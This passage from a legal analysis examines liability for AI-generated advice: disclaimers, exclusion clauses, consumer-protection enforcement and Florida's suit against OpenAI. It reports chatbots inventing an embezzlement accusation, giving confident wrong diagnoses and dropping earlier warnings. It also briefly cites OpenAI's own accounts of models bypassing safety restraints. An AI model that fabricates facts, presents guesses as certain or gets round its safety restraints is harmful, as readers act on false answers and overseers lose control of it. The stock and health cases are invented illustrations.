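The best-known American case in which disclaimers helped an AI company win is *Walters v. OpenAI*. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarized the parts of the complaint he pasted in. He then supplied a link, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents online. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary saying that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl had a copy of the complaint and worked out within an hour and a half that the accusation was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

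Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds, two of which relied partly on the warnings. She held that the output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. OpenAI's terms and notices warned of errors. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not read the link and had no information from the period when the foundation sued, as AEI notes. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT makes things up.

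Cason also held that Walters had not shown carelessness. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. She treated the warnings as further evidence of care. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to invent facts was itself negligent, but she thought accepting that argument would impose strict liability. Her remaining ground, that Walters admitted he had suffered no damage, did not depend on the warnings.

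The ruling is a weak guide to advice cases. Riehl disbelieved the answer, whereas the reader with the embolism acted on it. Riehl also had two specific signs that the answer was unreliable, while a general notice about mistakes would not have given the health reader a specific reason to doubt "muscle strain". *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a commentary posted on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that if general warnings were enough to defeat defamation claims, suits of this kind would be over. It also suggests that small companies may struggle to match the standard of care that OpenAI in effect sets for itself. A site that copied OpenAI's notice but did none of its testing would have only part of the defence that succeeded.

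In January 2024, before OpenAI won, the court refused to dismiss the case, although the company was already relying on the warnings in its terms of use (Ballard Spahr, 2024). A publisher with a similar notice should therefore expect to pay for evidence and experts before the notice helps.

German judges were less receptive in the 2026 ruling against Google over its AI search summaries. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), the court rejected the defence that users know AI output "should not be blindly trusted". The two rulings can be reconciled because Cason concerned what one well-informed reader believed, while the German court considered summaries shown to the general public.

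### Exclusion clauses that the law voids

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) contain a good example of a modern exclusion clause. OpenAI provides its services "as is", and users agree that they rely on the output at their "sole risk" and not as a substitute for professional advice. The terms cap OpenAI's total liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. If the two invented sites copied this cap, the health reader could recover at most $100 of the $180,000 bill, and a subscriber who had paid for a year could recover at most $240 of the $20,000 loss. But the clause applies only as far as the law permits, and several bodies of law restrict it.

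Section 215 of the Investment Advisers Act voids any term that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act. The SEC also treats some of these terms as misleading, because a client who reads one may wrongly conclude that suing is pointless. In its 2019 interpretation, it wrote that an adviser could rarely, if ever, properly use such a term with a retail client to escape liability that the client cannot waive. In 2022 it fined an adviser, Comprehensive Capital Management, $50,000 over a term of this kind. The SEC could take the same approach to a chatbot that gives personalised investment advice, but probably not to the stock site, which is likely to fall within the publisher exclusion.

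The stock subscriber has a different protection. Section 29 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any term that waives compliance with that Act, so a $240 cap could not limit recovery for fraud under Rule 10b-5. It could limit recovery on an ordinary contract claim, since American courts often enforce caps on liability for purely financial loss. Courts generally make exceptions for fraud and, in many states, gross negligence, so a subscriber would generally have to prove one of these to recover more than $240.

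The leading American case on medical waivers is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). Hugo Tunkl signed a form on entering a university hospital that released it from liability for its employees' negligence, provided that it had chosen them carefully. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the release because it affected the public interest. The court listed six typical features of such agreements:

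- the business is of a type that the state generally regulates
- the service is of great importance to the public
- the business offers it to anyone who meets its standards
- the business has much greater bargaining power than the customer
- it uses a standard contract with no option to pay more for protection against negligence
- the customer comes under its control

An agreement needs only some of these features to be invalid. Most of them fit the health site reasonably well, because it answers medical questions from anyone on standard terms. Its lawyers would argue that the reader could have used another site, called a nurse or gone to hospital, and was never under the site's control the way a surgical patient is under a hospital's. It would not help them much that the site is free, because the court in *Tunkl* rejected any distinction between paying and non-paying patients. A California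 court would probably refuse to enforce the exclusion, although extending a rule about hospitals to a web page would be new.

Exclusion clauses are even weaker against product liability claims. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), the same court held that a car dealer could not use its sales contract to avoid strict liability for an injury. If the judge in the San Francisco cases decides that ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI's $100 cap would offer little protection against the product liability claims.

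European rules on injury are stricter and more explicit. In the UK, section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 bars businesses from using a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. German law voids standard terms that exclude liability for negligent injury or for other losses caused by gross negligence. The rule on gross negligence could help a German subscriber who argued that it was grossly negligent to sell unchecked figures from software known to invent them.

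Article 15 of the EU's new Product Liability Directive prevents companies from limiting or excluding their liability to an injured person by contract. The 1985 rules contained a similar ban, so sites launched before 9 December 2026 cannot do so either. A recital in the new Directive adds that a company cannot make a defective product safe simply by warning about it. This would matter to a site that listed every danger in its terms but had no check for emergencies.

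For financial loss, English law has moved from enforcing disclaimers towards testing whether they are reasonable. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the bank that gave the careless credit reference won because it had supplied the reference "without responsibility". In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a similar notice against an ordinary house buyer, because the notice was unreasonable under a 1977 statute. British businesses, including paid stock sites, also cannot exclude their duty to provide consumer services with reasonable care.

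An arbitration clause may hold up even if the liability cap does not, because courts are more willing to enforce a term that still lets users bring a claim. But the clause can make a small claim too expensive to pursue. OpenAI requires most users in the United States to arbitrate disputes individually and bars class actions, although users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account. If 25 or more claimants with the same lawyers file similar demands within 90 days, the arbitration service groups them in batches of up to 50.

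### Readers who never accepted the terms

An exclusion clause works only against someone who agreed to it. OpenAI's American terms state that people agree "by using" the services, and its *Europe Terms of Use* treat use as enough to form a contract. American courts require more when a user did not actually know about the terms. The company must then show that it gave reasonably conspicuous notice and that the user did something that clearly signalled agreement. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause because the websites mentioned their terms in tiny grey type that was easy to miss.

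The stock site probably has a binding contract, because a subscriber who enters card details and ticks a box has agreed to the terms, even without reading them. Few people read them. In an experiment reported in Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, 543 students signed up for an invented social network, and almost all missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child. Courts enforce unread terms because businesses could not otherwise use standard contracts, but the fact that so few people read them helps explain why legislatures void the harshest ones.

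The health site's position is much weaker. If a reader types a question into an open page with a link to the terms at the bottom, a court may well find that the reader never agreed to them. A person who receives a forwarded stock note has not agreed to anything either. Relatives who sue over a death often bring their own claim, so an arbitration clause the dead person accepted may not bind them.

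Risk warnings and statements about how to interpret information do not need anyone's agreement to take effect. Walters had never accepted OpenAI's terms for the conversation in question, but he still lost partly because of the information Riehl had received from those terms. The health site could use a warning in the same way if it could prove that the reader saw it or should have seen it.

### Why fine print rarely cures a bold claim

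To decide whether a page breaks the federal ban on deceptive practices, courts look at its *net impression*, the overall message a reasonable consumer takes from it. They do not check the truth of each sentence separately.

In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), the defendants posted small cheques, usually for $3.50, that looked like refunds or rebates. Anyone who cashed one signed up for a monthly internet service, as the small print disclosed. The Ninth Circuit still found the mailing deceptive, because the truthful small print did not change the impression that the cheque created.

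StockStream's page would be vulnerable under this test. A reader told that the AI "never invents information" will assume its figures are reliable and take a later line about possible inaccuracies to mean an occasional error at most. A health site creates a similar problem if it invites people to "find out what is causing your leg pain" but states elsewhere that it does not diagnose. Both publishers would do better to drop the promise than to enlarge the disclaimer.

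Warnings matter more under the separate ban on unfair practices. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) lists three elements of unfairness: the injury is substantial, consumers could not reasonably avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A specific warning can help a company show that people could have avoided the harm. "Check important information" is more realistic advice for the stock subscriber, who can look up a company's accounts for free, than for a breathless reader, who cannot examine their own lungs.

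Injured readers can often use these rules themselves. Every state has a similar statute, and nearly all of them let consumers sue, according to Gillis and colleagues. Many states also let successful claimants recover their lawyers' fees. Such a claim could help the stock subscriber because the economic loss rule often does not apply to it. However, some courts have held that these statutes do not cover securities transactions.

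### How often AI answers contain disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models' answers included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The researchers asked models from five developers 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

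The 2022 baseline is shaky because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The study also used the developers' programming interfaces, so it did not count labels that a company prints beneath the chat window. Most importantly, it did not count "consult your doctor" as a disclaimer, because the phrase doesn't mention the model's own limits. More worrying, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies, where a wrong answer can do the most harm.

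A November 2026 audit of 41 models by Flathers and colleagues examined 35,055 answers to mental health questions. An AI judge found that 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified, while 85% recommended seeing a professional. In a sample of 200 answers, human coders found that recommendation in 74%, compared with the judge's 85%, so the true share may be lower.

Models gave this recommendation in 95% of answers to patients and carers, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. Denials of status varied widely by model. Twenty-one models included one in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. The researchers found no clear pattern across model generations, so the decline Sharma and colleagues measured may not apply to every developer.

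The two studies together suggest that answers from many models now include advice to see a doctor but no disclaimer that the model is not one. The advice may be more useful than the disclaimer because it gives the reader something to do. But it is much weaker legal protection if the same answer gives a confident diagnosis, because a reader may take "see your doctor if it persists" as permission to wait.

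### Whether warnings change what people do

Experiments suggest that a warning's effect depends on its wording. In *Worthless Warnings?* (2010), Mercer, Palmiter and Taha tested the familiar notice in American mutual fund advertisements that past performance does not guarantee future results. The notice did not make people less willing to invest in the advertised fund or lower their expectations of its returns. A stronger version, which told them that high past returns generally do not persist, worked much better.

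*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an invented AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

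Both experiments used hypothetical choices, so they cannot show how a frightened person with chest symptoms would behave. They still give a claimant a good argument that a standing label is a poor warning. They also fit the FCA's finding that most young investors already know AI makes mistakes.

### Provider policies and the *Winters* allegations

Developers also use their policies to shift responsibility to others. In October 2025 OpenAI barred the use of its services for the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic made similar changes that August, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. Some news reports took OpenAI's change to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. *No change in our terms* (Kanchwala, 2025) reports that Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of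 health AI, replied that "model behaviour remains unchanged".

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes ChatGPT's terms as a way to shift liability to users. A fair case can be made for such terms, since adults bear some responsibility for how they use a tool that its maker describes as fallible. But a ban in the terms is a weak defence if the product does not enforce it. If ChatGPT interprets test results when asked, OpenAI can hardly call such requests an unforeseeable misuse.

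The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November and is narrower on this point. It prohibits "building or offering" AI tools that give *others* tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a professional is appropriately involved. It also prohibits suggesting that the AI holds professional credentials. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) does not list the new wording on licensed advice among the main changes.

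A patient who asks ChatGPT about their own symptoms does not appear to break the new rule, so OpenAI would struggle to blame the patient for a breach. But a health site that uses an OpenAI model to answer strangers' questions about symptoms might well break it, which would help OpenAI enforce any indemnity against the site.

Scott Winters alleges in his suit that ChatGPT's warnings faded as he used it. According to the complaint, filed by Tech Justice Law, ChatGPT answered a question about a numb thigh in October 2024 with advice on when to seek care and a reminder to consult a healthcare provider. When Winters asked about a prostate test result in February 2025, it interpreted the result without that reminder and offered to help with a treatment plan. The only standing label, according to the complaint, read "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info."

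If Winters proves this, the early reminders may hurt OpenAI more than they help it. They would show that the model could give a suitable warning, and a jury might conclude that he took their disappearance as a sign that his later questions were safer. OpenAI can reply that the model had already warned him and that its terms repeated the warning. The October 2025 policy does not help OpenAI, because it came three months after the embolism.

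### Italy's commitments on false output

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has treated the lack of a clear warning as a possible unfair practice. In June 2025 it began investigating the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users about false output. It closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* explains that DeepSeek had argued that no developer can completely eliminate hallucinations, or invented output, and that it was already meeting its duties by improving its data and technology.

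The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced in April that it had closed similar cases against Mistral, a French developer, and NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots. The companies added permanent warnings in Italian below their chat windows and clearer information for people about to register or pay. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing false output. NOVA AI agreed to explain that it passes on other chatbots' answers without combining or processing them.

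The authority did not find that any of the companies had broken the law. It can reopen the cases if they do not keep their commitments, with fines of up to about $11.6 million each, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*. The commitments set a useful minimum for the visibility, language and timing of disclaimers. They do not protect a company from an injured user's claims, and DeepSeek's promise to improve its technology suggests that the authority wanted more than a disclaimer.

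### What makes a disclaimer stronger or weaker

Courts give the most weight to a warning that names the danger that occurred. In a 1993 case over bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, the Third Circuit dismissed investors' fraud claims because the prospectus had warned in detail that the casino might not earn enough to repay them. The judges added that vague, standard warnings would not have been enough. This rule protects forecasts and opinions, so it would not help the stock site, whose note misstated earnings that the company had already reported.

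A specific warning beside the figure it concerns, such as "Nobody has checked this figure against the company's accounts" with a link to the accounts, is far stronger than a line at the foot of the page. In a long conversation, a warning is stronger if it reappears whenever the user describes a new symptom. The publisher should also keep records of what each reader saw, because it may get no benefit from a warning it cannot prove it displayed.

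A confident answer weakens the warning next to it. A reader who sees "It is muscle strain" followed by "consult a doctor" has to choose between two messages, and the first is more specific. Advertising that promises accuracy also weakens the warning. So can overuse, since a reader who sees "see a doctor" after questions about hiccups may ignore it after a question about breathlessness. A warning can even help the claimant, because it is evidence that the company knew about the risk. If a simple check would have caught the emergency, a jury may ask why the company relied on a warning instead.

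In the hypothetical health case, a general notice that AI makes mistakes probably would not defeat the $180,000 claim, and the reader may never have agreed to any exclusion of liability. A clear instruction alongside the answer to go to hospital for breathlessness could defeat it. In the hypothetical stock case, terms that the subscriber accepted at payment might cut a contract claim from $20,000 to $240, but they would not protect the site from a proven fraud claim.

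## Consumer protection enforcement by public authorities

A $240 cap on liability that a stock subscriber accepted at checkout does not bind an attorney general, who never agreed to the terms, even if it binds the subscriber. The US Supreme Court applied this principle in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), when it let a federal agency sue an employer in court even though the employee had agreed to arbitrate.

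An authority also has less to prove than a private plaintiff. It must show that a practice was likely to mislead reasonable people, but not that anyone relied on the advice or lost money. Deleted chat logs therefore matter much less, as does doubt about whether a reader would have gone to hospital anyway. SLUSA, which ended the class actions against Schwab and Meta, does not restrict state enforcement. Section 230 still applies to most civil suits by a state, although a company would struggle to argue that its own advertising is someone else's content.

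Public enforcement has disadvantages for consumers because the authority decides which cases to bring and what remedies to seek, and any penalty usually goes to the government.

### The tests for deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A misleading claim counts as deceptive only if it is *material*, meaning likely to affect what consumers do, but the FTC does not have to prove intent. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A site that advertises 99% accuracy without having measured it violates Section 5, even if a later test confirms the figure.

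A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. If the stock site's notes were worthless, its 5,000 subscribers would together lose $100,000 a month in fees, even if none of them traded on the notes.

Every state has a similar statute, and many states direct their courts to consider the FTC's interpretations, but the details differ. Florida's complaint against OpenAI relies on a state test under which a practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, unethical or substantially injurious to consumers. The FTC stopped treating immorality as a separate ground in 1980. Florida can therefore argue that a company behaved unethically without first weighing harms against benefits, although it also pleaded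 the federal test.

### Claims about accuracy, testing and credentials

The federal case closest to automated advice publishing concerns legal advice. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot it promoted as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had neither tested whether the software worked as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

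The FTC commissioners approved the final order unanimously in January 2025. It requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC said the proposed version covered claims to replace any professional service, so it would also have applied to claims about replacing an accountant. The agency did not have to show that a particular document was wrong or that a customer had lost a case. A site that calls its model "as good as a doctor" could face the same charge.

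Investment services written by people have faced similar cases. In 2020 the FTC sued RagingBull.com, which sold subscriptions to stock and options tips, over claims that ordinary people could make steady profits by following its traders. The company settled in 2022 for $2.425 million. The FTC can therefore still sue a newsletter over its advertising even if the newsletter does not have to register with the SEC under *Lowe*. In health, the marketer of MelApp, a phone app advertised as able to assess melanoma risk from a photograph, paid $17,963 in 2015 because the FTC considered the claim unproven.

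Texas's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies concerned the company's advertised claim that its software had a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Dallas company's software summarised patient records and drafted clinical notes, and at least four major hospitals in the state were sending it patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the state called the advertised rate "likely inaccurate".

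Such a low rate is hard to prove. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Utah's prescription pilot, reviewers would have to read 300,000 notes without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. At a minute a note, that would take 5,000 hours.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its figure was accurate, Healthcare Dive reports. It signed an *assurance of voluntary compliance*, a written commitment to the state, and paid nothing. The agreement requires clear and conspicuous disclosures about its accuracy metrics, according to Holland & Knight (2024). The company also said that the attorney general's press release "misrepresents" the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

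No court tested the Texas allegations, so the settlement set no precedent. The customers were also hospital staff, whereas automated advice goes straight to the public. But Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* concludes that states do not need new AI laws to act, a lesson that applies to any publisher. Pennsylvania's case over Emilie's licence number and the SEC's cases over false AI claims suggest that general law covers false credentials just as easily.

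### A wrong answer with no promise attached

Even if the health site had advertised nothing and offered only a box marked "Ask a question", an authority could call its reply, "it is muscle strain", a misleading statement, because it was false and mattered to the reader. But one wrong answer to one person is hard to describe as a practice, and authorities usually look for a pattern.

The FTC has also long been cautious about policing what publications contain. Under a 1971 policy, the *mirror image doctrine*, it generally does not challenge advertising for a book that accurately reflects the book's contents. A similar exception did not protect the author Kevin Trudeau because his infomercials called his book's weight-loss plan easy, although the book prescribed a severe diet and hormone injections. A federal court ordered him to pay $37.6 million for violating an earlier FTC order. The stock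 site could have the same problem if it advertised its notes as checked against company accounts when nobody checks them.

The case is harder when a company promises nothing but knows from its own tests how often its model is wrong. The argument for treating its silence as deceptive is that answering a medical question implies that the answer is good enough to act on, and readers cannot learn the error rate themselves.

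The FTC considered a similar failure to warn in *International Harvester* (1984). The company had known for years that hot fuel could spray from its tractors when a driver loosened the fuel cap. The accidents had seriously injured about a dozen people, and the company had sold more than a million of the tractors. The commissioners decided that the silence was not deceptive, because selling a tractor does not imply that it is free of every rare hazard. They found it unfair because the burns were severe, drivers could not guard against a danger they did not know about, and an effective warning would have cost little. On this reasoning, an authority should rely on unfairness if dangerous answers from an automated adviser are rare, and has a better argument for deception if they are common.

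Companies have several good arguments against having to publish their error rates. Doctors, newspapers and search engines also make mistakes, and no general rule requires them to publish an error rate. Most people already know that chatbots are fallible. A single figure could also mislead, since the error rates that Fraile Navarro and colleagues measured depended heavily on the test format. If companies faced liability for knowing their error rate, some would stop measuring it.

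The result may depend on how the authority defines the practice. If the practice is offering machine-written health answers, the benefit to people who cannot see a doctor may well outweigh the harm. If it is running the service without a filter for danger signs, the company saves only the cost of the filter and will struggle to defend the omission. The narrower definition seems fairer because it targets a fault that the company could have fixed without closing the service.

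The FTC has recently moved away from broad theories of liability. In 2024 it ordered Rytr, an AI writing service, to stop offering a tool that produced customer reviews containing details the user had never supplied. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the agency to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. The FTC set the Rytr order aside that December, concluding that the original complaint had not established a violation. DoNotPay had made an unsupported claim about its product, while the objection to Rytr was mainly about what users might do with the text. A publisher that makes no promises about its product therefore faces more risk from the states than from the current FTC.

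### *Florida v. OpenAI*

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the broadest state case so far on 1 June 2026, suing five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman in the circuit court for Highlands County. Four of the ten counts rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and *public nuisance*, which covers conduct that harms the community as a whole.

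The advertising theory is conventional. Florida alleges that OpenAI's advertisements promote ChatGPT as able to help run a farm, price a family's products and manage people's healthcare, but never mention that it can be wrong. The state also cites Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It contrasts these claims with evidence of mistakes, including incorrect tax advice that came with the assurance "You do NOT need a CPA [certified public accountant]".

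Florida's lawyers cite the Oxford experiment by Bean and colleagues to claim that AI misdiagnoses people as often as they misdiagnose themselves. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models were much better at naming conditions when the researchers questioned them directly than when ordinary people did. OpenAI can argue that the errors came partly from how people and the models communicated. Florida can reply that the results for ordinary people matter more, because they are the ones who see the advertisements.

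Only about half a dozen of the 171 paragraphs of factual allegations in Florida's complaint concern health or financial advice. Most describe suicides, shootings, children's use of ChatGPT and Altman's record as an executive, so the state could win without a ruling on ordinary bad advice.

Florida wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, damages (including treble and punitive damages), and its legal costs. It also wants permanent court orders against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, failing to warn of them, or collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. Under Florida's statute, a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The statute excludes claims for personal injury or death, which should not prevent penalties for false advertising but may limit the state's ability to recover money for physical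 harm under it.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida asked to return the case to state court, calling the company's reasons "frivolous" and "preposterous" (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026).

In September the federal court sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). It held that it lacked jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a breach of federal law, such as Florida's count that treats alleged breaches of a federal children's privacy law as unfair practices. The court also rejected *complete preemption*, a rare rule under which federal law displaces a state claim so thoroughly that the claim becomes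 federal. OpenAI can still argue in state court that the privacy law overrides that count, because ordinary preemption is a defence available in either court.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without guardrails set by third parties and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that he relied partly on OpenAI's own accounts of its models bypassing safety restraints. OpenAI told them it was committed to working with Florida and other states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

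That statement does not address the legal claims. OpenAI has given a fuller answer in three private suits over the Florida State University shooting. It argues there, as it usually does, that ChatGPT is not a product, and also that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. OpenAI could use the first argument against Florida's two product liability counts, but that argument would not help against the deception counts, because Florida's statute covers services as well as goods.

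Uthmeier's request to restrict model development goes well beyond the advertising theory. A judge who accepted that OpenAI's advertisements mislead Floridians could order the company to correct them without deciding how it may build its next model. The parts of the case about what OpenAI tells consumers therefore look most likely to produce an order and are also the most relevant to a small publisher.

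### How penalties add up

The maximum total penalty a company faces depends on what a court counts as one violation, which could be a false advertisement, each person who saw it, or each payment that followed. In *United States v. Reader's Digest* (1981), the magazine company had broken an FTC order by mailing promotions that resembled cheques and money. A federal appeals court agreed that each of the roughly 17.9 million letters was a separate violation. At the $10,000 maximum then in force, the company could have owed $179 billion, but the penalty was $1.75 million, or about ten cents a letter.

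Suppose the stock site promises that its software never invents figures, and an authority proves the promise false. The table again uses a hypothetical 100 subscribers in each state and counts one violation per subscriber.

| Authority | Maximum per violation | Maximum for the stock site |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | $10,000, if wilful | $1 million |
| Texas | $10,000 | $1 million |
| New York (false advertising) | $5,000 | $500,000 |
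| California (unfair competition) | $2,500 | $250,000 |
| FTC | $53,088 at the 2025 rate, but not for a first breach of section 5 | $265 million for all 5,000 subscribers |

If Florida persuaded a court to count every monthly payment as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for a year's subscriptions would rise to $12 million, ten times the site's entire revenue.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5 of the FTC Act, but it can seek penalties from a company that breaks an existing order or certain rules. The Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the agency's power to seek injunctions does not let it recover consumers' money.

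The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act is particularly relevant to subscription sites. It requires sellers to disclose all material terms before charging customers for renewals, and even a first breach can lead to penalties. In its 2021 case against MoviePass, a cinema subscription service, the FTC argued that the company broke this law by concealing how it obstructed customers' use of the service. The FTC could try a similar argument against a site that sells monthly access to "verified" notes without disclosing that nobody verifies them.

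Settlements are far lower than these maximums, partly because judges who set FTC penalties must consider the company's culpability, its past conduct, its ability to pay and the effect on its business, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. An authority also gains little by bankrupting a small publisher, and a settlement changes the company's behaviour sooner than a trial would. RagingBull paid less than 2% of the $137 million that the FTC had accused it of taking from consumers.

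The stock site is more likely to have to refund part of its subscription fees than to pay any amount in the table. Each month of fees refunded would cost the site $100,000 and return $20 to the subscriber who lost $20,000. Authorities usually base refunds on what customers paid the company, not on what they lost by trading.

### Federal attempts to limit state AI laws

Since 2025, Republicans in Washington have tried to restrict state regulation of AI. A proposal in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. A late compromise shortened the period to five years and exempted laws on unfair and deceptive practices, as long as they placed no undue burden on AI systems. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

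President Trump's executive order of December 2025 then assigned a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the FTC to issue a policy statement on when section 5 overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output. The policy statement would not bind judges and would have little bearing on Florida's deception claims, which concern statements the state considers false.

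Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, which makes a law that cancels state powers outright less likely. Republicans have resisted that idea too, as the 99–1 vote indicates, and Uthmeier is a Republican. Walker and Lotz see his suit as a test of how far states can restrict AI companies while the federal government declines to regulate them.

General consumer protection statutes are the safest legal basis for state enforcement because, like Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, they do not mention AI. A court could still reject a particular remedy, such as an order that effectively set national rules for model development.

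### Britain and the European Union

Since April 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a business has broken consumer law without going to court first. It can fine the business up to 10% of worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher. Ten per cent of the stock site's revenue is only $120,000, so the £300,000 limit would apply, which is roughly a third of the site's annual revenue. British and EU law both ban misleading statements and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, and neither requires the authority to prove that anyone lost money. National authorities enforce the EU rules, as Italy's did in its cases against DeepSeek and other AI companies. For widespread breaches that several countries tackle together, EU law requires each country to set its maximum fine at 4% or more of the company's turnover in the countries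 concerned.

In the invented stock case, an authority could act fairly easily if the site had promised accurate or verified figures, but the subscriber would probably recover some fees and little of the $20,000. In the invented health case, an authority would have a good claim if the site had advertised reliable diagnoses, but a claim based only on the muscle-strain reply would be much harder. Neither claim would be likely to cover the reader's $180,000 bill.
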